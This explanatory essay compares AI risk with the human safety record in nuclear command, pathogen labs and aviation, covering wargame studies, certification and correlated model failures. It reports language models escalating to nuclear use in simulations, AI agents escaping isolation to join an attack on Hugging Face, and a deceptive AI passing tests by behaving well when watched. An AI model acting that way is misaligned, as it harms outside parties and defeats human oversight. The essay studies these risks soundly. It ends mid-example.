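As of late 2026, AI in these three fields mostly sorts data and offers advice. Presidents and officers still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, laboratory staff still handle pathogens, and pilots and controllers still direct aircraft. It is hard to tell exactly how much AI does in nuclear command because governments disclose little. Most public information concerns the United States.

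### Nuclear warning and intelligence

More than 60 specialists met in Washington in February 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they identified eight parts of the nuclear system where AI can be used: weapons research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, running the forces from day to day, and directing them in war. They did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer overall, and thought it depended on what the AI was used for.

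American missile warning already relies heavily on software to process infrared and radar data, but people still interpret the results and judge the threat, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for software that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources and look for connections that analysts might miss. Agahi adds that AI could help operators recognise warnings caused by faulty equipment.

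Detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is an attack. In 1960 officers dismissed an alarm from the Greenland radar partly because Khrushchev was in New York, which the radar could not detect. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote a background paper for the Washington meeting, expects AI to add only modestly to the risk of a false alarm because the present system is already semi-automated, though he gives no figures. He also points out that AI can learn to recognize missiles from extensive records of past launches, but none of those launches began a nuclear war, so it has no examples of a nuclear attack to learn from.

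AI is better established in intelligence analysis. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning to make the first pass through its satellite images, because there are too many for people to examine. Long notes that much American targeting, both nuclear and conventional, relies on these images.

In June 2026 the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in using AI for intelligence, conventional operations and office work. Three months later the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, said that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise. Both accounts can be right if AI reaches nuclear command mainly through intelligence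 that conventional forces also use. Williams's examples are the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

Agahi also draws a warning from the war in Iran, where American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets much faster than before. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. The use of AI in the campaign does not establish that it picked this target, but the case shows how much harm can follow when nobody checks the intelligence behind a strike well enough.

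### Planning, communications and the launch decision

Nuclear planners already use computer models for jobs such as working out bomber routes. Long thinks AI would be particularly useful for adaptive planning, which means drawing up, during a crisis, an option that no existing plan includes. He cautions that planners could then produce options faster than leaders can consider them.

The known work in communications is defensive. Scharre and Depp report progress in using AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Long suggests that AI could also find new routes for launch orders if an attack damaged the network. He considers logistics and maintenance the safest uses because they closely resemble civilian work. He thinks AI might also prevent handling errors like those the US Air Force made in 2007.

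For the decision itself, an American president has a binder of reference material called the Black Book. Long imagines replacing it in stages. The pages could move to a tablet, which could then be linked to databases. Later, software could predict what the president wants to know, and finally it could recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. Long thinks each stage probably adds risk, and because each is a small change from the one before, it is hard to say where to stop.

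No nuclear-armed state has announced that it uses AI to advise its leader on a launch. In Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton, says that major powers already use AI in wargames, but that it is uncertain how far they use it in real military decisions. Zhao expects them to be more tempted to use AI in these decisions when time is very short. One participant in the Washington meeting said that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk.

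Handing the launch decision to AI would be the most extreme step. Long thinks it might appeal to a leader who fears a first strike and trusts neither a successor nor the generals. The Soviet Union was in roughly that position when it built Perimeter, which needed no AI.

### What the promise of human control covers

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so publicly together, and Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven nuclear-armed states that have made some such commitment, all except Israel and North Korea.

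The statement is a political promise, with no inspections and no definition of control. It covers the decision to use the weapons but not the warning, analysis and planning that lead up to it. Suppose a president has six minutes to decide whether to launch, and a screen shows a 97% probability that an attack is real. If he orders a launch, a human has made the decision and the promise has been kept, even though he had no way to check the number. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in much the same position. Williams asks what human control means when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has sped up events so much that they need more AI to keep up.

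Long calls agreements on human control "the lowest-hanging fruit". The next steps would involve verification, but states are reluctant to let rivals inspect their command systems. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

A government can do some of this alone. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic checks of how well its nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and could be tested adequately. She doubts either assumption holds for AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommends tests designed for nuclear uses, covering false alarms, deception by an enemy, and the performance of the operators and the AI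 together. Joint testing matters because even good software may make a crew perform worse if they stop questioning it.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers cannot observe AI in a real nuclear crisis, so they have tested language models in simulated ones. An earlier study, from 2021, found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to involve nuclear use, according to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models, now long obsolete, act as decision-makers for rival nations. All the models escalated at first. Most of their actions were peaceful, but most models occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

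In the experiment that drew the most attention in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games (Payne 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

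| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nuclear alerts or posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| At least tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a threat of strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. No model chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

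The 95% is a share of games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A critical essay on LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or worse in at most 11% of its actions. This is compatible with the 95% figure, because a model with an independent 11% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 85% of 16-turn games. Even one use would be unacceptable in a real crisis, but "95%" makes nuclear strikes sound like the models' usual choice.

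The essay objects mainly to how the game handled accidents. To imitate the confusion of war, the game gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of being replaced with one that was one to three steps more severe, and never with a milder one. The 46 accidents occurred in 86% of the games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Both wars were counted as GPT-5.2's, so the 14% in the table includes no war that GPT-5.2 chose. Some press coverage made this worse, with Jacobs describing the accidents as cases in which the models exceeded what their own reasoning had recommended. Payne has published his results, so anyone could recount the games using only the actions that the models chose.

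Accidents cannot explain all of the escalation, since they happened only after a model had chosen a nuclear-level action. A different experiment suggests that the models' instructions matter more. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war, even when Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

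League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson admit they do not know which difference mattered. An experiment that varied the goal and the menu separately, with many runs of each version, would show the effect of each.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training texts. The classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. This explanation is plausible but untested, and on its own it does not explain why Red and Blue kept the peace until one of them received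 new orders. Panda and Reddie are more convincing when they say that we can learn about language models from these games, but very little about how human leaders would behave.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a much larger and simpler test. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models to choose between not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. They varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times with the options in a new order each time. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 8 to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, but chose to use it in under 2%.

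These rates are far below Payne's, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Each of Payne's games gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, against an opponent who may also be escalating, while a single question gives it only one. Jensen and colleagues also found that the average rate of nuclear threats and use varied by country, from 31% when the model advised North Korea to 10% when it advised the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias. A quarter of the answers they reviewed for China, for example, mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

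The models often gave inconsistent answers. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore get opposite advice. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models, chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

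Jensen and colleagues did not test experts on these scenarios, so there is still no human baseline for them. They cite an earlier comparison in which models could be more aggressive than national-security specialists in a simulated US–China crisis, but it used older models and included no nuclear options.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames using language models should not influence military plans or a real crisis unless someone has made an auditable case that they are safe to rely on. One reason is that a model may both play a country and rule on whether its moves succeed, so its mistakes can pass for events in the game. Matlin would use such games only to look for faults in AI systems that might influence decisions. The experiments by Payne and by League and Dawson are useful in that way, though none of them can measure how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike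 in practice.

### Pathogen research

Biologists routinely use AI to predict protein shapes and design new proteins, and many ask chatbots to explain a procedure or suggest why an experiment failed. People still do most of the hands-on work with dangerous pathogens, so spills and needlestick injuries remain human errors. The main worry about AI in this field is that it could replace an expert teacher and enable untrained people to make something dangerous.

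*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the rest with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, and an improvement of 7 points would double the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not settle whether they helped a little.

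The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document describing the tests of a new model, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Assessing its own product, the company reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model does not cross the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because a well-resourced group already has trained staff and equipment, which the novices lacked. The best check would be to repeat the trial with 2026 models, but nobody has yet published such a study.

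### Aviation

Airliners are highly automated, but nearly all of that automation is conventional software that does not learn from data. Regulators check such software partly by requiring engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. This does not work for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. No line of its code defines what a runway looks like. Testing cannot replace this tracing either, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave in 1993.

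EASA's proposed answer is *learning assurance*, which it described in guidance in 2024 before putting its first draft rules on AI out for consultation in November 2025. The idea is to check how engineers built the system as well as what it does:

1. The developer defines the conditions in which the system may operate, such as the types of runway, the weather and the time of day.
2. The developer shows that the training data cover those conditions, and sets other data aside for testing.
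3. After training, engineers stop the model from changing and test it on the data it has not seen. They also check that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output.
4. They confirm that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they tested.
5. Once the system is in service, the operator monitors its performance and watches for conditions outside the ones in step 1.

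EASA sorts AI into three levels: systems that assist a person, systems that work with a person as a team, and systems that act largely on their own. Its detailed guidance covers the first two. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in service. The second kind is much harder to certify because it may change after engineers have tested it. Both agencies intend to start with less critical uses and build up experience.

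Designers can also add a separate monitor that checks the network's output. Both could still fail from a common cause, such as fog, if the monitor uses the same landing-camera images as the network. The developer would have to show that the monitor uses different information, such as radio signals from the ground.

For small networks, a mathematical proof can replace some testing. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues examined experimental networks for a drone collision-avoidance system. They proved, for example, that certain networks would never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof covers every input in the stated range, including ones that no tester would have tried, but only for the properties that somebody thought to check. Networks that interpret camera images are also far larger and harder to analyse.

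In air traffic control, AI mostly makes predictions. The Maastricht centre, which manages high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, uses machine learning to predict which routes aircraft will fly, since they often deviate from their flight plans. Its managers can then see which sectors will be busy and staff them accordingly. A wrong prediction may leave a controller with more traffic than expected, but it does not send two aircraft towards each other. NATS, the main British air traffic control company, has worked with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to test AI controllers that give instructions to aircraft in a simulated copy of English airspace, though human controllers still give the instructions in real airspace.

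## Whether the human record carries over to AI

In nuclear command, pathogen research and aviation, people still make the decisions that could end in catastrophe, so AI has no safety record yet in that role. Any forecast of AI's worst outcomes has to start from the human baseline and adjust it, and there is disagreement about how large the adjustment should be.

### What stays in place when the expert changes

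Part of the safety record never depended on experts and should carry over to AI. Many safeguards work the same way whether a person or a machine does the job. If software flew an airliner, the number of seats would still limit the deaths on board. A pathogen that barely spreads between people would spread no faster if a machine had handled the sample.

AI could also remove some human errors. Software does not tire, so it can monitor a quiet display for more than half an hour without becoming less reliable. Corrections also spread faster. In 1974 United could warn its own pilots about the approach to Dulles but had no way to warn TWA's, whereas a developer who corrects a model can install the correction in every copy.

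Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the fullest case that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI where mistakes are costly, because regulators demand evidence and badly controlled AI loses money. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because it was too dangerous to let them learn by crashing. Waymo, known for its caution, did better in that market than Cruise, which lost its licence.

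Narayanan and Kapoor use a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to explain why organisations are slow to trust complex models. The medical software company Epic supplied the tool to hospitals. It did well in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The example also supports the other side, because the fault got past the tests and hospitals did use the tool.

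*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is right, but slow adoption would still give people time to learn from early failures. How much they learn would depend on whether those failures resemble later ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, so it does not cover nuclear command. For accidents with civilian AI, they prefer a comparison with nuclear power to one with nuclear weapons because, they argue, accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them, which gives its government a motive to regulate. This reasoning fits aviation well but pathogen research less well, because an epidemic can cross borders.

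### A thousand teams or a thousand copies

The most common objection to applying the human record to AI is that copies of a model share the same faults. In the earlier example of the monitoring stations, the copies always failed together. In practice, copies would share only some of their failures, but even a small share can matter. Suppose 1,000 human teams do the same dangerous job at separate sites. Each team independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, so together they average one failure a year. The chance of ten or more failures in the same year is about 1 in 9 million.

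Copies of one AI model then replace the teams, and each copy fails a tenth as often, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. Nine-tenths of that probability comes from local causes, such as a broken sensor, that affect one copy at a time. The other tenth comes from a flaw in the model that strikes every copy together. The expected number of failures a year is

1,000 × 0.00009 + 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1

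This is a tenth of the human figure. But the shared flaw makes all 1,000 copies fail in one year out of 100,000. Local causes almost never produce ten failures in a year, so the chance of ten or more failures in a year is also about 1 in 100,000, roughly ninety times the chance with human teams.

The result depends heavily on the size of the shared part. In every row below, the AI's expected number of failures is 0.1 a year.

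| Share of the AI's failure probability that strikes all copies together | Chance of ten or more failures in a year | Compared with independent human teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically zero | Far lower |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 million | About the same |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 9 times |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 93 times |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 465 times |

The AI may still be the better choice. If the harm from each failure adds up, replacing the teams with the AI removes nine-tenths of the total harm. If 10% of the AI's failure risk is shared by all the sites, a joint failure would cancel that gain only if it did as much harm as about 91,000 separate failures. Harm on that scale is hard to imagine for a thousand unconnected sites, but easier to imagine if the sites are one another's backups.

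The example is also too favourable to the human teams, because real teams are never fully independent. They learn from the same manuals and buy from the same suppliers. In 2004 and 2005, one company's mistake sent the 1957 influenza virus to thousands of laboratories. If 1% of the human teams' failure probability struck all of them together, their chance of ten or more failures would rise to about 1 in 100,000, the same as the AI's. Because the AI fails a tenth as often overall, the shared fraction of its failure probability must be more than ten times the humans' before it is more likely than they are to have ten or more failures.

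Milder links between teams also matter. Suppose that in one year out of 100, a war or an epidemic makes every team five times as likely to fail. The chance of ten or more failures is then about 3% in a bad year, or roughly 1 in 3,000 a year overall, which is about thirty times the AI's figure. But a bad year would almost never produce 100 failures, while the model's flaw would still produce 1,000. The human teams could therefore be more likely than the AI to cause a disaster that takes ten failures, but less likely to cause one that takes several hundred.

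If ten different models ran 100 sites each and their flaws were unrelated, ten or more failures would be ten times as likely as with a single model, at about 1 in 10,000 a year, because any of ten flaws could cause them. But each flaw would disable only 100 sites, so it would be practically impossible for all 1,000 to fail together.

### How much different models have in common

AI models from different companies may still share many flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Pairs from the same developer agreed only a little more often than other pairs. The more accurate two models were, the more their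 errors agreed, even when they had different developers and designs. A customer who buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

Models from different companies also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that on 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. Some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data.

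None of these figures corresponds to the shared part in the example above. When something surprising happens, sensible people who forecast separately will also be wrong in the same direction. Suppose two models each get 1% of easy questions and 39% of hard ones wrong, and half the questions are hard. Each model is wrong 20% of the time, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. Both are actually wrong on 7.6%, although the only thing they have in common is that the same questions are hard for both.

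Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters by reanalysing data that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they allowed for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement shrank sharply in most cases and turned slightly negative in some. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the question as hard and the results don't show the blind spot. OpenAI's models looked unrelated when analysed alone, and the correlation appeared only as Jo and colleagues added models from other companies. They concluded that they could not tell which explanation was right.

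When two monitors miss the same case, the reason matters less to a safety engineer than the fact that both missed it. The reason does matter when comparing models with people, because people also find hard cases hard. Testing human experts and several models on the same cases, taken from the actual job, would be more useful than another leaderboard. The comparison of raters on AI safety questions was a small step toward this. It found that a human and a model overlapped less than two models did.

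Buyers also have little reason to pay for variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared decision rule can look best to each user but leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. An airline acts sensibly when it picks the safest model, but it bears little of the harm that can result when every airline depends on the same one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this danger, which they compare to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and argue for keeping the market open to many developers.

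AI systems can also fail together by influencing one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so 700 out of 1,200 is not an estimate of how often a typical agent would take part. The 700 agents also did not decide independently, which is a reason to doubt any calculation that treats a thousand agents as a thousand separate trials.

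### Whether people can react in time

A shared flaw does less damage if the copies fail at different times. Suppose each of the 1,000 copies would fail at a random moment during the year, and engineers need a week after the first failure to find the pattern and withdraw the model. About 19 more copies will fail in that week. If all the copies fail within an hour, the engineers will be too late to save any.

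Critics worry that AI systems will act faster than people can correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that engineers already control systems that act faster than people can. In nuclear reactors, narrow automatic controls handle the fast tasks while people stay in charge of the whole reactor. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading may have contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision, because they expect that person to start approving decisions without scrutiny. They prefer audits, automatic monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access.

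A circuit breaker needs a safe state to switch to, which stock exchanges and most laboratories have. Nuclear command does not, because doing nothing after a warning of attack is safe only if the warning is false. The reply is therefore strong for laboratories and weak for nuclear command. The 2010 circuit breakers also came after a crash that the market survived, and a first failure may not be that mild.

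Slow changes can be just as hard to catch. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a fault that engineers met in the 1970s and 1980s in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run. A controller could work smoothly for a long time, suddenly begin to oscillate, and then settle down again. During the calm period, its data varied too little to keep the settings accurate, so they drifted. Anyone judging the controller by its hours without trouble would have become more confident in it while the risk was rising.

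A model that stops learning before it enters service, as European regulators propose for aircraft, cannot drift in this way, although the world around it can still change. Williams and Yampolskiy also apply normal accident theory and argue that a larger role for AI makes a system harder for its operators to understand. If so, operators may take longer to recognise a failure even when it unfolds slowly.

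### A system that works against its safeguards

A fault tree assigns each safeguard a fixed probability of failing. That is reasonable for a valve in a mechanical system, where nothing is trying to get around it. It is less reasonable for a safeguard on an AI system that can plan, because a safeguard that stops random errors may not stop a system that deliberately searches for its weak point. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an experiment in which researchers disturbed a trained system in ways chosen to make it fail, and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have revealed.

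The human record includes hostile insiders, such as the Germanwings co-pilot and probably the sender of the anthrax letters. Each acted alone, and their colleagues did not share their motives. If training gives an AI model a harmful aim, every copy of the model may have it.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's two replies is that organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more responsible job. This testing catches a system that misbehaves openly, but a system that behaves well whenever it is being tested would pass.

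Their other reply is that deception is "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and keep safeguards outside the model. These are advantages, and nobody can inspect a pilot's brain in the same way. But a detector that shares the model's weaknesses may miss the same things. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it tended to overrate less accurate ones, because it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistakes.

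Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we do not know whether the true risk is zero. This uncertainty is a good reason to do research, but it does not make the risk small. If there is a 10% chance that the yearly risk is 1% and a 90% chance that it is zero, planners should use the average, 0.1% a year. They would object that nobody has a sound basis for the 10%, because AI has no useful set of similar past events from which to estimate it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the low accident rates of airlines are not a sound basis for a reassuring estimate of the risk from advanced AI either.

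The institutions that would expose such behaviour are also less developed than aviation's. If an airliner crashes, the law requires an investigation whether or not AI was flying it, so the investigators do not depend on an invitation. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI chose the period METR could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions in drafting the report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by outsiders.

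### When the shortage of experts was itself a safeguard

Besides doing an expert's job, AI could give expert knowledge to people who would misuse it. Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack suggests that money alone was not enough to succeed. Suppose 30,000 people have the skills to carry out a biological attack, and each year one in a million of them tries. There would be an attempt about once every 33 years. If AI gave the same skills to three million people who were equally inclined to use them, there would be about three attempts a year. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why a lower error rate in laboratories would not be enough to establish that AI had reduced the overall risk.

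Narayanan and Kapoor answer that information about biological weapons is already widely available online, and that the best defences restrict dangerous materials and equipment. Those defences work whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook, and AI can improve them by helping to screen for dangerous genetic sequences. Their argument gets some support from the trial in which AI failed to turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, although the models tested are now out of date.

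The past record cannot show how well the remaining defences would hold, because until now an attacker has needed both the skill and the materials. If few people had the skill, controls on materials may hardly ever have been seriously tested. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention a long-standing view that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics. Their reply is therefore partly a proposal for government action, and it is reassuring only to the extent that governments carry it out.

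The physical barrier is much higher for nuclear weapons than for AI. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, points out that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once a developer releases them. A terrorist group with good advice from a chatbot would still have to obtain fissile material such as enriched uranium.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

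Researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology are mostly interested in how governments controlled nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* examines 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, including the technology's early years, security strategy, international agreements and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy say that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect because it is software, and comes mainly from private companies. There has also been no AI disaster like Hiroshima to create agreement about the danger.

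The review's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even though the two differ. Some researchers borrow concepts, as in a proposal that adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states' ability to attack each other's AI infrastructure deters them from seeking dominance. Others study failures such as the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Such bold plans also make it easier to discuss equally bold ones for AI.

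This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it does not justify carrying over an accident rate, which would require the two systems to fail in similar ways. The works in the review offer lessons for governance and do not calculate such a rate. Some also warn that there is only one nuclear history, and that nobody can rerun it to see how much of it was luck.

Makrehchi looks at a longer history and is more hopeful, arguing that societies eventually learned to govern every earlier disruption. But the examples include the Black Death, and a society can recover from a disruption that kills a large part of its population.

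A safer technology could still lead to more accidents. In one model from the review, Stafford and colleagues (2022) analysed races between rival developers and found that investing in safety can increase the danger if it encourages them to deploy less mature systems sooner. Heavier use can have a similar effect. If an AI system fails a tenth as often per task as human experts, but people use it for twenty times as many tasks, the number of failures doubles.

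## Setting numerical safety targets for AI

Regulators could set absolute limits on AI failures as well as comparing AI with human experts. For aircraft and reactors, they already decide how often a failure of a given severity may happen, and the manufacturer or operator has to argue that its design stays below that limit.

### Where the existing targets came from

The limit for airliners, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. It decided that system faults in a new design should cause at most one such accident in ten million flight hours.

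Nobody could check a design against that figure without analysing every system on the aircraft and adding up the results. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 *failure conditions* (such as the loss of all hydraulic pressure) that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share of the risk:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

This history comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American guidance for manufacturers. The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, the older European guidance, says that the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". The FAA has kept the limits because aircraft designed to them have proved acceptably safe. The limits allow less harmful failures to happen more often.

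| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew; passengers in distress, possibly injured | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on; a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to one failure condition for one hour of flight. If airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 60,000 hours each, a condition exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of causing an accident. A hundred such conditions would cause about six accidents. If every airliner in the world had that many and flights averaged two hours, they would cause about eight accidents a year, as many as all the fatal accidents IATA counted in 2025. System failures cause only some of those accidents, so real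 aircraft must be doing better than the limit.

The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and it does not let manufacturers rely on them alone. A design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that failure. If experience suggests that a failure can happen, manufacturers cannot dismiss it by calculating its probability as one in a billion. The JAA also cautioned against relying on a clean record, writing that experience of a failure not occurring "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

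The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its reactor safety targets on the risks that people already face. It decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so a reactor could add at most 5 in 10 million. A similar rule covers cancer. Because these risks are hard to calculate for each plant, the commission's staff also use a simpler target of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years (NRC 1997). If the world's 440 or so power reactors all just met this target, one would suffer core damage about every 23 years.

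The same paper acknowledges that the staff had not said how confident anyone must be that a plant meets the goals. This matters because if an engineer's best estimate is one in 20,000, but one in 2,000 can't be ruled out, the plant meets the target on the best estimate and misses it on the pessimistic one.

The Pentagon's limit on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation in normal conditions is one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. If each of the 63,000 or more weapons that existed in the 1980s had only just met this limit, the chance of even one such detonation would have been about 1 in 16,000. This standard is far stricter than the limits for aircraft and reactors, under which regulators expect some accidents.

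### A small fault tree

Suppose pilots lose control of the elevator, the surface that pitches an aircraft's nose up and down, in either of two ways:

- The main hydraulic supply fails while the valve that brings in the backup is stuck. The supply fails once in 100,000 hours. The valve sticks once in a million hours, and nobody notices until mechanics test it, which they do every 100 hours. The chance that it is stuck at any given moment is therefore at most 1 in 10,000.
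- Both flight-control computers fail in the same hour. Each fails once in 100,000 hours.

Engineers multiply the probabilities within each route, as before, and then add the two routes together.

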